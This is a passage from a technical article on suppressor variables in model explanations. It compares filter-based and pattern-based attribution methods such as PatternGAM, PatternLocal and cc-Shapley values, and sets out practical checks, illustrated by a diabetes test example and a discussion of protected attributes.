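They also depend on how many features the expert sees. Suppose each feature on a list of five has a 10% chance of surprising the expert even when the model is sound, independently of the others. The chance of at least one surprise is then 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If a faulty model has the same five features plus a flaw that surprises the expert 70% of the time, the chance of at least one surprise is 82%. If 20% of models are faulty, the probability of a fault after at least one surprise is 33%, about half what it was when only 10% of sound models were surprising. An expert who examines a long list should therefore expect to find something odd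 in many sound models.

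## Can attribution methods be made to leave suppressors out?

A method can give suppressors a score of zero if it measures how each feature varies with the model's output instead of how much weight the model gives that feature. Stefan Haufe and six colleagues proposed this for linear models in a 2014 paper on brain imaging. They call the weight vector the model's filter, because it extracts the target from the features. They call the covariance of each feature with the output the model's pattern, which shows which features contain the extracted signal.

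### From filter to pattern

In the breakfast example, the best model computes 0.4 × glucose − 0.16 × carbohydrate plus a constant, so its filter is (0.4, −0.16). Diabetes raises glucose by 40 and leaves carbohydrate unchanged. Wilming and colleagues call such a list of effects the signal pattern, which here is (40, 0). Each extra gram of carbohydrate raises glucose by 0.4 and carbohydrate by 1, so the distractor pattern is (0.4, 1). The filter has to cancel the distractor, and it does, because 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.16 × 1 = 0. This cancellation is the only reason carbohydrate has a nonzero weight.

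An analyst with a fitted linear model and its data can recover the signal pattern, up to a scaling factor, by multiplying the weights by the covariances of the features:

aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, f(x)) = Σₖ Cov(xⱼ, xₖ) · wₖ

In the two-feature problem, x₁ has a variance of 1.8, of which 1 comes from the target and 0.8 from noise. The variance of x₂ is 0.5, and the covariance between the features is 0.506. With the weights 0.703 and −0.711, the pattern is:

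- x₁: 1.8 × 0.703 − 0.506 × 0.711 ≈ 0.91
- x₂: 0.506 × 0.703 − 0.5 × 0.711 ≈ 0

The second value is exactly zero even before rounding, and Wilming and colleagues show that this holds for any noise strength and correlation in this problem. The variance of x₁ must include the target's contribution. If it included only the noise, x₁ would get only 0.20, though x₂ would still get zero.

Dividing the pattern by the variance of the output gives slopes of 1.42 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. When the output is higher by 1, x₁ is higher by 1.42 on average and x₂ is unchanged on average. The pattern thus describes a model that runs in the opposite direction, from the output to the features.

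The zero depends on how the analyst fitted the model. In a least-squares model, each feature has the same covariance with the output as with the target. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* points out that in linear discriminant analysis, a standard classifier, the pattern is the difference between the two classes' average feature values. For a well-fitted linear model, the pattern therefore gives almost no information beyond each feature's covariance with the target.

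Many models are fitted with a penalty on large weights, which makes the cancellation incomplete. Adding 0.1 times the sum of the squared weights to the squared error in the two-feature problem changes the weights to 0.68 and −0.57 and the pattern to 0.93 and 0.06. Sampling error has a similar effect. In a sample of 100 cases, chance would typically give x₂ a covariance with the target of about 0.07 in size, compared with 1 for x₁.

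Two related methods also give x₂ zero. A marginal plot shows the average output among the cases with a given value of a feature. The plot is flat for x₂, while for x₁ it rises from −0.64 at x₁ = −1 to 0.64 at x₁ = 1. The feature importance ranking measure (FIRM) summarizes the plot by the standard deviation of that average over the data, about 0.68 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. Unlike a covariance, both methods can detect a curved relation, such as an output highest at both extremes of a feature.

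### Patterns for every unit of a network

Kindermans and colleagues extended patterns to neural networks by treating each unit as a linear model. They used the training data to estimate how each of the unit's inputs varies with its output. Many units output zero whenever the weighted sum of their inputs is negative, so for these units the estimate uses the cases where the sum is positive.

PatternNet and PatternAttribution then work backwards through the network, as a gradient calculation does, but replace the weights with other numbers. PatternNet uses the patterns and produces a picture of the signal in the input. PatternAttribution uses the product of each weight and its pattern entry, and produces a score for each feature. For the linear model above, these products are 0.70 × 1.42 = 1 for x₁ and −0.71 × 0 = 0 for x₂.

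The result can change if a network does the same calculation in two steps. Suppose the first layer computes h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₂, and the second outputs 0.70·h₁ − 1.41·h₂, which is the same function of x₁ and x₂ as before. PatternAttribution gives all the credit to h₁ and none to h₂, because h₂ is uncorrelated with the output. But x₂ is part of the signal for h₁ because the two vary together, so x₂ receives about 30% of h₁'s credit even though it is a distractor for the whole network.

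This may help explain why PatternNet and PatternAttribution have done poorly on the nonlinear tasks of XAI-TRIS, the tetromino benchmark. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* gives this weakness as a reason for seeking a different extension.

### Correcting the curves of an additive model

Doctors who read the curves of an additive model, such as the pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues, can make the same mistake as people who read weights. The best model in the breakfast example is additive. Its curve for carbohydrate is a straight line that falls by 0.16 per gram, and nothing in the line shows that it is only a correction to glucose.

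Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, propose a method called PatternGAM for this (GAM stands for generalized additive model). It first applies the pattern formula to each feature's curve instead of to the feature itself:

aᵢ = Cov(fᵢ(xᵢ), g(ŷ)) / Var(g(ŷ))

Here fᵢ is the curve and g(ŷ) is the sum of all the curves. For a yes-or-no target, g(ŷ) is usually the log odds. In the breakfast example, the correction has removed breakfast's effect from the sum, so the sum doesn't depend on carbohydrate and carbohydrate gets zero.

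These numbers are hard to interpret because the curves can have any scale, so PatternGAM also redraws each curve. It fits a logistic regression that predicts the target from that curve alone, then multiplies the curve by the resulting coefficient and adds a constant. A classical suppressor gets a coefficient of zero, so its curve becomes flat.

Clark and colleagues applied this to a model that uses MIMIC-IV, a large set of hospital records, to predict deaths. They found a classical suppressor and a negative suppressor, a feature that was somewhat informative but used by the model in the opposite direction. Redrawing flips the curve for such a feature. A third feature predicted death on its own, but the model did not use it alongside the others. On XAI-TRIS, PatternGAM did significantly better than popular attribution methods and the usual reading of the curves.

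When PatternGAM redraws a curve, it can only stretch, flatten or flip it. If a model fits a straight line to a feature whose real association with the target is U-shaped, the new curve may be almost flat even though the feature is informative. PatternGAM would also keep asthma's misleading curve in the pneumonia model, because asthma patients really did die less often.

### Correcting a local explanation

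*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions* introduces PatternLocal, a method that explains one prediction at a time. PatternLocal starts with a local linear model, such as the one LIME fits around the case. It then runs the local model on real training examples, giving more weight to those close to the case, and measures how each feature varies with the model's output. Measuring how features vary with the true answers would explain the task instead of the model.

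A toy problem with three features shows what this can achieve. Two independent signals, s₁ and s₂, determine the target, which is 1 if they have the same sign and −1 if they don't. The features are:

x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d, x₃ = d

The target has the same structure as the hallway lamp, and x₃ is a suppressor that reveals the distractor d. The product (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃) equals s₁·s₂, so its sign always matches the target. At s₁ = 1 and s₂ = −1, the gradient of the product is (−1, 1, 2), which gives the suppressor twice as much importance as either informative feature. The local model's output, −x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃, equals s₂ − s₁ because d cancels. If s₁ and s₂ have equal variance, the pattern is proportional to (−1, 1, 0). PatternLocal can therefore credit two features that are informative only together and leave out the suppressor.

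According to the published proof, this works for any neighbourhood that treats all directions alike, but the proof uses the covariances of the whole dataset, which change when nearby cases get more weight. Suppose s₁, s₂ and d all have a standard deviation of 1, and the weights follow a normal curve of width h around the case. The suppressor's score, relative to that of each informative feature, is then 2 / (h² + 1). This is 0.02 at h = 10 and 0.2 at h = 3, and at h = 1 the suppressor gets as much importance as each informative feature. With a narrower neighbourhood, the scores describe the model's local behaviour better but move back towards its raw weights.

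The choice of width also affects the benchmark results. For each method with adjustable settings, the researchers ran 200 trials on a separate set of images and kept the settings whose attributions came closest to the known answers. PatternLocal had four settings to adjust, LIME had one, and several competitors had none. Users with real data have no known answers to tune against, so they should probably expect less accurate attributions.

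With that advantage, PatternLocal clearly beat the other attribution methods on the XOR and moving-shapes tasks of XAI-TRIS, although simple edge detectors matched or beat it on moving shapes with smoothed noise. Another experiment on the XOR task kept the strength of the shapes fixed and gradually replaced independent noise with smoothed noise. Every other method got worse, while PatternLocal stayed about the same. Because only the noise changed, this is good evidence that suppressors cause some of the errors.

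The results on brain scans with artificial lesions were mixed. The researchers measured how far the importance would have to move to match the lesions (0 is a perfect match) and what share of the importance fell outside them. For PatternLocal and LIME, they first divided each scan into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels.

| Method | Distance, all scores | Distance, only scores above 0.9 | Share outside lesions, all scores | Share outside lesions, only scores above 0.9 |
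|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.102 | 97% | 83% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.196 | 97% | 98% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.166 | 89% | 54% |

PatternLocal had the lowest distance of any method tested only after the researchers discarded every score below 0.9. Even then, it placed more of its importance outside the lesions than integrated gradients did. Its advantage over LIME is more consistent, and LIME is the fairer comparison because PatternLocal corrects LIME's output.

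The conference version of *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* adds a test on EEG recordings of people imagining movements and calls the resulting explanations physiologically plausible. This means the explanations match what experts expect, but that match cannot show whether the features PatternLocal left out were suppressors.

PatternLocal also needs enough training data near each case, and it needs each feature to mean roughly the same thing in every example. Brain scans in a standard position meet the second condition fairly well, but ordinary photographs often don't, because the same pixel may show a dog in one picture and grass in the next.

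### Concepts inside a network

Researchers can also confuse filters with patterns when they look for concepts inside a network. A concept activation vector is a direction in a network layer that represents a human concept, such as a band-aid in a photograph of skin. Researchers usually find it by training a linear classifier to separate the layer's activity on images with the concept from its activity on images without it, then using the classifier's weights as the vector. Those weights are a filter, so distractors influence them.

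Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, use the pattern instead. For a concept that is either present or absent, the pattern is the average activity with the concept minus the average activity without it. They tested this by inserting concepts into images, for example by adding timestamps to photographs of skin lesions or brightening X-rays of hands. Comparing the network's activity on the same image with and without the concept gave them the true direction.

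In all 13 convolutional layers of the VGG16 network, the pattern was closer to the true direction than the filter was. The filter was better at detecting the concept. Pahde and colleagues therefore recommend using filters to detect a concept and patterns to study how it affects the network.

One such question is whether the network's output changes when its activity moves in the concept's direction. In a two-dimensional example, the researchers built a model whose output did not depend on the concept. The filter still indicated an effect, which changed with the distractor's orientation, while the pattern correctly indicated no effect.

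The researchers also used the directions to repair networks that relied on the timestamp as a shortcut. They trained the networks further with a penalty for using the timestamp's direction. In VGG16, the timestamp's share of relevance, measured with layer-wise relevance propagation, fell from 62% to 26% with the pattern, but only to between 54% and 60% with four kinds of filter.

In another network, ResNet18, the same share fell only from 30% to 28%, but accuracy on images that all had a timestamp rose from 54% to 73%, compared with at most 60% for the filters. The heatmaps barely reflected this large improvement, perhaps because this attribution method tends to highlight conspicuous objects whatever a network has learned. The repair also lowered ResNet18's accuracy on clean images from 84% to 76%.

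### Setting the other features instead of observing them

The methods above use only the model and the data. Martin and Haufe argue that no such method can remove the effect of suppressors in general, because the effect depends on what causes what. Their causal-context Shapley values (cc-Shapley values) require a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects.

An ordinary Shapley value compares predictions with and without a feature while the analyst observes various sets of other features. A cc-Shapley value makes the same comparisons, but with the other features set from outside, as in an experiment. Causal researchers write this as do(S), where S is the set of other features. Setting a feature cuts the arrows from its usual causes. The importance of feature Xⱼ in the context S is:

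E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

Here E is the expected value of the target Y, which is the probability of disease when Y is the presence of a disease. The cc-Shapley value averages this difference over all sets S, with the same weights as an ordinary Shapley value.

In the breakfast example, suppose an experimenter could fix a patient's glucose at 135. The reading would no longer be evidence of diabetes, because the experimenter caused it, and there would be no effect of breakfast to correct for. Breakfast therefore gets a score of zero, instead of the −18 percentage points it gets from ordinary Shapley values. Glucose keeps its score of +3.5 because nothing else in the example affects what the patient eats, so setting breakfast gives the same result as observing it.

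One drawback is that cc-Shapley values, unlike ordinary Shapley values, generally do not add up to the whole change in the prediction. In this example the prediction falls by about 15 points, yet a doctor would see one positive score of 3.5 for a patient who almost certainly does not have diabetes.

Martin and Haufe prove that a feature's cc-Shapley value is zero if every path between the feature and the target in the causal graph contains a collider. Setting a collider from outside removes the arrows into it, so setting it, unlike observing it, cannot create an association. cc-Shapley values therefore have the statistical association property, provided no effects in the graph cancel exactly.

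Methods that use a causal graph can still credit features that are informative only together. When two hallway switches control one lamp, each switch gets a score of +¼ or −¼, because the switches cause the lamp's state, and setting one switch leaves the other informative. An encryption key gets zero because its causal graph is different, although its data look the same as a switch's.

Other researchers had already combined Shapley values with causal graphs, but for different purposes. Martin and Haufe compare several versions on the breakfast example:

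| Version | Credits glucose? | Credits breakfast? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Shapley values | Yes | Yes |
| do-Shapley, which also sets the feature under study | No | No |
| Causal Shapley values, which explain the model's output | Yes | Yes |
| Asymmetric Shapley values, adapted to explain the target | Yes | No |
| cc-Shapley values | Yes | No |

The second version gives no attribution to glucose or breakfast because neither causes diabetes in the example. It is suited to questions about treatment, while a diagnosis relies on effects of the disease. The adapted asymmetric version works in this example, but it can give zero to a symptom that the disease produces through an intermediate step.

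In the simulation where high BMI got mostly negative Shapley values, its cc-Shapley values were positive, in line with its real effect. Martin and Haufe also returned to their 3,000 random linear systems and found that when the second feature was mainly a collider, setting it instead of observing it left the first feature's weight almost unchanged. An algorithm recovered the causal graphs from the data in this test, but it relies on linear relationships and non-normal noise, both of which the simulation guaranteed.

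In a test on real data, a model predicted the level of a protein called PKA from seven other proteins whose causal relationships to it are known. One of the seven, PKC, had a slight positive association with PKA by itself. Its ordinary Shapley values were mixed or negative, while its cc-Shapley values stayed slightly positive. The known causal graph contains several colliders between the two proteins, so collider bias is a reasonable explanation for the difference. But nobody knows the correct importance scores for these proteins, and agreement with the simple association cannot prove that a score is right.

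The main obstacle in practice is getting the causal graph right. It has to include every common cause of the variables, and data alone can rarely determine it. A mistake in the graph can bring the problem back. For example, if an analyst wrongly drew arrows from both breakfast and glucose to diabetes, breakfast would again get a large negative score. Images are harder still, because a pixel has no fixed meaning on which to base its place in a graph.

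The computation also grows quickly with the number of features, because Martin and Haufe's procedure fits two new models for every possible set of other features. Each feature has 128 such sets when there are eight features in total, and 524,288 when there are 20.

### What the corrected scores hide

A pattern depends on both the model and the data, so the same model can have different patterns in two hospitals. Suppose the correlation between the noise in the two features falls from 0.8 to 0.4 in a new hospital. The weights are unchanged, but the pattern becomes 1.09 for x₁ and −0.18 for x₂, because the model now subtracts too much of x₂. This change could be a useful warning, but only if an analyst recalculates the pattern on the new hospital's data.

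A pattern can also give a positive score to a feature the model ignores. If a model uses age but not hair colour, grey hair still gets a positive score because it varies with the output. Conversely, patterns and marginal plots give both hallway switches a score of zero. To avoid missing such combinations, PatternGAM has to score pairs of features as well as single ones.

The methods give different results when a model has learned a chance pattern, for example by putting weight on the bed number. The linear pattern still shows this, because the bed number varies with the model's output. PatternGAM's curve for the bed number would flatten if the analyst redrew it using enough new patients, since bed numbers don't predict their survival. The bed number's cc-Shapley values would also be zero, because Martin and Haufe calculate them for the target, not for a particular trained model. Two models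 trained on the same data would therefore get identical scores, even if only one of them relied on the bed number.

Even when a suppressor is legitimate, giving it a score of zero can hide the cause of a wrong prediction. If a nurse mistypes the carbohydrate entry, an explanation that scores breakfast at zero points the doctor to the glucose reading, which is correct, instead of the mistyped entry.

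## How can one tell whether an unexpected feature is a suppressor, a shortcut or a mistake?

When an expert says that a highlighted feature makes no sense, the analyst should first check whether the model uses the feature at all. A simple test is to change the feature's value in some real cases, leave the other features alone and compare the outputs. The changes should be large, because a small one can miss a feature whose effect has levelled off. If the outputs stay the same, the attribution method is probably at fault. If they change, the feature could be:

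- a suppressor
- a shortcut, or a feature linked to the target by some other confounder
- a real cause or effect of the target that the expert doesn't know about
- part of a pure interaction, like one switch of the hallway lamp
- a chance pattern that the model learned by overfitting

The table shows what further checks would typically find, given enough data.

| Explanation | Marginal association with the target | Held-out accuracy when refitted without it | Correlation with other important features | Their weights when it is dropped | Second method or retrained model | Another site | Known causes |
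|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressor | None or weak | Falls | Yes, with the feature it corrects | The corrected feature's weight shrinks | Still highlighted, except by pattern methods | Works if the measurement works the same way | It affects another feature, not the target |
| Shortcut | Yes | Falls on data from the same source | Varies | Substitutes gain weight | Still highlighted | Often fails | The link comes from how the data arose |
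| Unknown real effect | Usually | Falls, unless other features replace it | Varies | Substitutes gain weight | Still highlighted | Usually works | A link is plausible but untested |
| Pure interaction | None | Falls | Not necessarily | The partner becomes less useful | Missed by methods that score features singly | Works if the same rule applies | The features act on the target jointly |
| Overfitting | None beyond chance | Stays the same or rises | Varies | Erratic changes | Often disappears with new training data | No benefit | No link |
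| Artefact of the method | Varies | Stays the same | Varies | No change | May disappear with another method | No effect | The feature may just be conspicuous |

### Does the feature help on new data?

To find out, the analyst retrains the model without the feature and compares the two models on cases neither was trained on. Burk and colleagues recommend repeating this over many random splits of the data, and cite advice to use between 10 and 25. Because the training sets overlap, an ordinary t-test makes the difference look more certain than it is. With 25 splits, a standard correction replaces the factor 1/25 in the variance with 1/25 plus the ratio of test cases to training cases. If each split holds back a tenth of the data for testing, the new factor is 0.04 + 0.11 = 0.15, so the standard error nearly doubles. Burk and colleagues note that nobody has specifically studied how well this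 correction works for this kind of retraining.

If accuracy stays the same, the feature may have been a chance pattern, or it may be redundant. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) warns that refitting without a feature can give it little or no importance even when it predicts well, because correlated features carry the same information. The analyst should therefore also remove the correlated features and check whether the unexpected one then helps.

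A more direct check for overfitting is to shuffle the target among the cases, train a model on the shuffled data and record the feature's importance. Ewald and colleagues describe repeating this to find the range of importance scores a feature can get by chance. A feature that reflects only a chance pattern should score within that range. Suppressors and informative features should both score above it, so this check can't be used to distinguish between them.

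Ewald and colleagues also describe comparing a feature's importance across many equally accurate models. If some of them don't use the feature, the task doesn't require it, although the model under review may still depend on it.

If an attribution method highlights the same feature each time a model is retrained, that does not prove the feature is informative. Haufe and colleagues point out that a suppressor's relationship with the feature it corrects is stable, so a method may highlight the suppressor consistently too. A second attribution method is useful only if it rests on different assumptions, such as a different baseline or a different way of filling in missing features. Sarpong and Commey want every study to report these choices. For a linear model, gradients and LIME both return the model's weights, so their agreement about a suppressor is not independent evidence.

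### Is the feature informative by itself?

Ewald and colleagues suggest testing the marginal association directly, since an importance score is an unnecessarily complicated way to measure it. The analyst should report a confidence interval, because a non-significant result may only mean that the sample was small. This matters even more if the expert has questioned many features, because the usual corrections for multiple tests make associations harder to detect. An analyst who relies on significance alone will then label too many features as suppressors.

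A feature's association with the target is rarely exactly zero, so it is more useful to compare what the feature adds to the others with what it explains alone, as in Velicer's definition of suppression. If it adds much more than it explains alone, its contribution must depend on the other features.

### Which other feature does it work with?

A suppressor must be correlated with the feature it corrects, so the analyst can start by checking correlations. *Role of Suppressor Variables in Primary Prevention Obesity Research* did this for emotional coping, then checked whether adding it increased the weights of the other features. The paper also looked for nearly duplicate features, because their weights are unstable. Its warning level corresponds to a correlation of about 0.89 between two features.

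The direction in which the weights change is informative. In a linear regression with two rescaled features, the first feature's weight is:

β₁ = (r₁ − r₂·r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the features' correlations with the target, and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other. *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* uses this formula to compare the first feature's weight, β₁, with r₁, its weight when used alone. If the second feature is a classical suppressor, r₂ is zero, so dropping it shrinks β₁. If the two features carry overlapping information about the target, dropping one usually increases the other's weight. Logistic regression is less suitable for this check because its weights tend to shrink when any useful feature is dropped, even one unrelated to the other features.

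When there are many features, the analyst can test possible partners one at a time. *Latent Profile Analysis of Distinct Patterns of Treatment and Assessment Practices* paired each puzzling predictor with every other predictor, and labelled the other predictor a suppressor if it made the puzzling one significant. Recording how much the weight changed would be better, since a tiny change can push a result across the significance threshold. *Assessing high-order effects in feature importance via predictability decomposition* (2024) describes a more general method for identifying which partners make a feature more useful and which make it redundant.

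The analyst can also compare a feature's weight with its structure coefficient, which is its correlation with the model's output. This comparison puts the pattern from the previous section on a standardized scale. According to *Investigating bias in squared regression structure coefficients*, a large weight with a small structure coefficient indicates suppression, while a small weight with a large structure coefficient indicates that the feature overlaps with others. *A Bayesian spatial model for neuroimaging data* reports structure coefficients for this reason, and also checks that the weights stay similar when the data are split differently.

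Researchers disagree about whether apparent suppression is often just a sign of an unstable model. *What makes domain knowledge difficult?* addresses this concern by repeating its analysis with several other methods, including cross-validation and ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, and found consistent results. An effect that disappears under such checks is probably not worth explaining to an expert.

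### Noise cancellation or interaction?

A feature with no marginal association that still improves predictions could be a suppressor or part of a pure interaction. To separate these, König and colleagues also fit a model that can only add the feature's effect to the effects of the others. They then divide the loss in predictive performance from removing the feature into three parts: what the feature explains alone, what depends on interactions, and what depends on its statistical relationship with the other features. The whole loss comes from the interaction for one of the hallway switches, and from the relationship between the features for a suppressor in a linear regression.

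The method measures squared error, so it is harder to use with yes-or-no targets. Effects that add up in log odds do not add up in probability, so the method may show some interaction even when the feature only cancels noise.

König and colleagues applied the method to 6,496 wines, using measurements such as density and residual sugar to predict quality ratings. Refitting ranked density and residual sugar among the most important features and gave citric acid almost no importance. The decomposition showed that citric acid was one of the best predictors by itself, but largely redundant with the other features. Residual sugar was useful mainly in combination with other features. Sugar makes wine denser, but sugar and density have opposite relationships with quality, so each partly masks the other's relationship unless the model includes both.

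The decomposition is consistent with two explanations of this result. Sugar itself may improve a wine's rating, or it may be useful only for correcting the density. Alcohol makes wine less dense, so a model can use density and sugar content together to estimate alcohol, which would help it predict ratings if tasters prefer stronger wines.

### The breakfast example

Suppose a diabetes specialist objects to a model that gives breakfast a negative weight. The table applies the checks to the imaginary population described earlier.

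| Check | Result | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Change breakfast from 60 g to 110 g at a glucose reading of 135 | The probability of diabetes falls from 66% to 0.07% | The model uses breakfast |
| Refit without breakfast | AUROC falls from 0.998 to 0.977, and the error rate rises from 1.5% to 5.0% | This is not overfitting |
| Compare breakfasts of patients with and without diabetes | The averages are equal | Breakfast is not informative alone |
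| Correlate breakfast with glucose | 0.50 | Glucose is the likely partner |
| Drop breakfast from a linear regression | The standardized weight of glucose falls from 0.94 to 0.71 | Breakfast strengthens glucose |
| Add the product of breakfast and glucose to the log odds | No improvement | This is not an interaction on that scale |

Removing the breakfast feature makes a random healthy patient about ten times as likely to score higher than a random diabetic one, though the fall in AUROC looks small.

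A real sample could not show that the averages are exactly equal. With 1,000 patients, of whom 150 have diabetes, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend about 4 g either side of the estimate. Even if the true difference were 4 g, breakfast alone would have an AUROC of only about 0.55. If breakfast contributed nothing else, adding it to glucose would raise AUROC by about 0.0002. The actual gain is 0.02, so breakfast must help mainly by making glucose more informative.

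The data are also consistent with another explanation. Suppose that carbohydrate raised glucose, that high glucose caused diabetes, and that carbohydrate also protected against diabetes directly, by just enough to cancel the harm. With the right numbers, every combination of breakfast, glucose and diagnosis would have the same probability as under the original explanation, so no amount of data of this kind could distinguish the two. Exact cancellation would be a strange coincidence, but a real dataset could show only that the association between carbohydrate and diabetes is close to zero.

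Martin and Haufe knew how the glucose test works, so they rejected the idea that one large breakfast protects against diabetes. They stress that a model trained only on data lacks this information. An experiment could also settle whether breakfast is a suppressor. If it is, patients who repeat the test after fasting will have lower readings but the same diagnoses.

Telling other explanations apart also requires outside knowledge. An encryption key and a light switch can produce identical data. A shortcut can look the same as a lasting, real relationship when all the data come from one source. Testing at another site helps only if the sites differ in whatever creates the shortcut. For example, the asthma pattern in the pneumonia records would probably hold at any hospital that also sent asthma patients straight to intensive care.

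### Asking the expert about the mechanism

Once the checks suggest a suppressor, the expert can judge the proposed mechanism instead of the list of features. In the breakfast example, a diabetes specialist could easily say whether carbohydrate raises a glucose reading and whether a single breakfast could affect who has diabetes.

In a linear model, the weights also give the size of the correction. Breakfast's weight has a size of 0.16 and glucose's weight is 0.4, so the model subtracts 0.16 / 0.4 = 0.4 units of glucose for each gram of carbohydrate. An expert can compare this with what is known about digestion. If the model subtracted 4 units per gram, or added glucose for a large breakfast, the suppressor explanation would fail even though breakfast does affect the test.

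Experts should probably state the direction and rough size they expect for a feature's effect before they see the model's answer, because people can find a reason for almost anything they have already been told. The person who raised the objection may not be the most useful expert to ask. A laboratory technician may know more than a diabetes specialist about what distorts a blood test, and a radiographer may know more than a radiologist about an X-ray machine's exposure settings.

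### When is a suppressor legitimate?

A suppressor is safe to use only if it affects the informative feature as it did in training, and if the people using the model measure the suppressor the same way. The next table shows how the breakfast model and a glucose-only model would perform under various changes. Both models keep the weights they learned in the original population.

| Situation where the model is used | AUROC with breakfast | AUROC with glucose only |
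|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 0.998 | 0.977 |
| Breakfasts vary more (standard deviation 40 g instead of 25 g) | 0.998 | 0.933 |
| A gram of carbohydrate raises glucose by 0.1 instead of 0.4 | 0.988 | 0.997 |
| Breakfast no longer affects glucose | 0.977 | 0.998 |
| Patients misreport breakfast (errors with a standard deviation of 25 g) | 0.977 | 0.977 |

A change in what people eat doesn't harm the model that includes breakfast, because its correction still works. The model that uses only glucose gets worse, so removing the unexpected breakfast feature would make the system less robust to this kind of change.

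Changes in how much correction is needed are more serious. If the clinic takes blood several hours after breakfast, carbohydrate will have less effect on the reading, and the model will subtract too much. In this example, the correction improves the ranking of patients only while the true effect is above 0.2 units per gram, half its value in training. Below that, the model would rank patients better without the breakfast feature.

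Recording errors can also remove the benefit, and AUROC may not reveal them. Suppose every patient at a new clinic fasts, and the model flags everyone with a predicted probability above 50%. If the staff record 0 g, the model detects 94% of diabetic patients. If they leave the field blank and the software fills in the old average of 60 g, the model subtracts the effect of a breakfast nobody ate and detects only 20%. AUROC is 0.998 in both cases, because the mistake lowers every patient's score equally, so their order doesn't change. The clinic would have to check the predicted probabilities as well as the ranking.

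A clinic can check a classical suppressor's correction before it knows any diagnoses. Since breakfast is unrelated to diabetes, a simple regression of glucose on carbohydrate among all patients should give a slope of 0.4. With 500 patients, the estimate would usually be within about 0.06 of the true value. The clinic can't check a shortcut this early, because it needs the diagnoses to measure whether the shortcut's relationship with the target may have changed.

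### Sex and other protected attributes

Haufe and colleagues point out that an auditor who finds a weight on a protected attribute, such as sex or race, must still determine whether the attribute helps predict the target or only corrects another feature.

Suppose a disease is equally common in men and women and raises a blood marker by 20 units. The marker averages 100 in healthy women and 110 in healthy men, with a standard deviation of 8 within each group. A model that has the patient's sex as an input can use a cut-off of 110 for women and 120 for men. A model without that input might use 115 for everyone.

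| Model | Ill women detected | Ill men detected | Healthy women wrongly flagged | Healthy men wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With sex | 89% | 89% | 11% | 11% |
| Without sex | 73% | 97% | 3% | 27% |

Sex is a suppressor here. If an auditor had it removed to treat men and women equally, the model would miss 27% of ill women but only 3% of ill men.

A correction can look just as legitimate in the data and still be unfair. In the earlier example, an aptitude test took 5 points off everybody in one group, and the model rightly added them back. Suppose instead that men are the lower-scoring group and the model is trained on managers' performance ratings, which average the same for men and women.

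The data would look the same if the test were fair, the women were better at the job, and their managers underrated them. The model would then reproduce the managers' bias by treating a woman who scores 75 like a man who scores 70. To tell the difference, an auditor would need evidence outside the training data, such as a study of the test's fairness or a measure of performance that doesn't depend on the managers.

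If changing only the recorded sex changes the output, an auditor can conclude that the model uses that entry, but not that the model disadvantages either group or that sex is related to the outcome.

A weight of zero does not prove fairness either. The model may get similar information from other features, or it may fail to make a correction that one group needs. Sex could also be both informative and useful as a correction, and the two effects could cancel in the weight. The auditor should therefore compare the error rates for men and women with and without the attribute, and investigate how the features and the target were measured.
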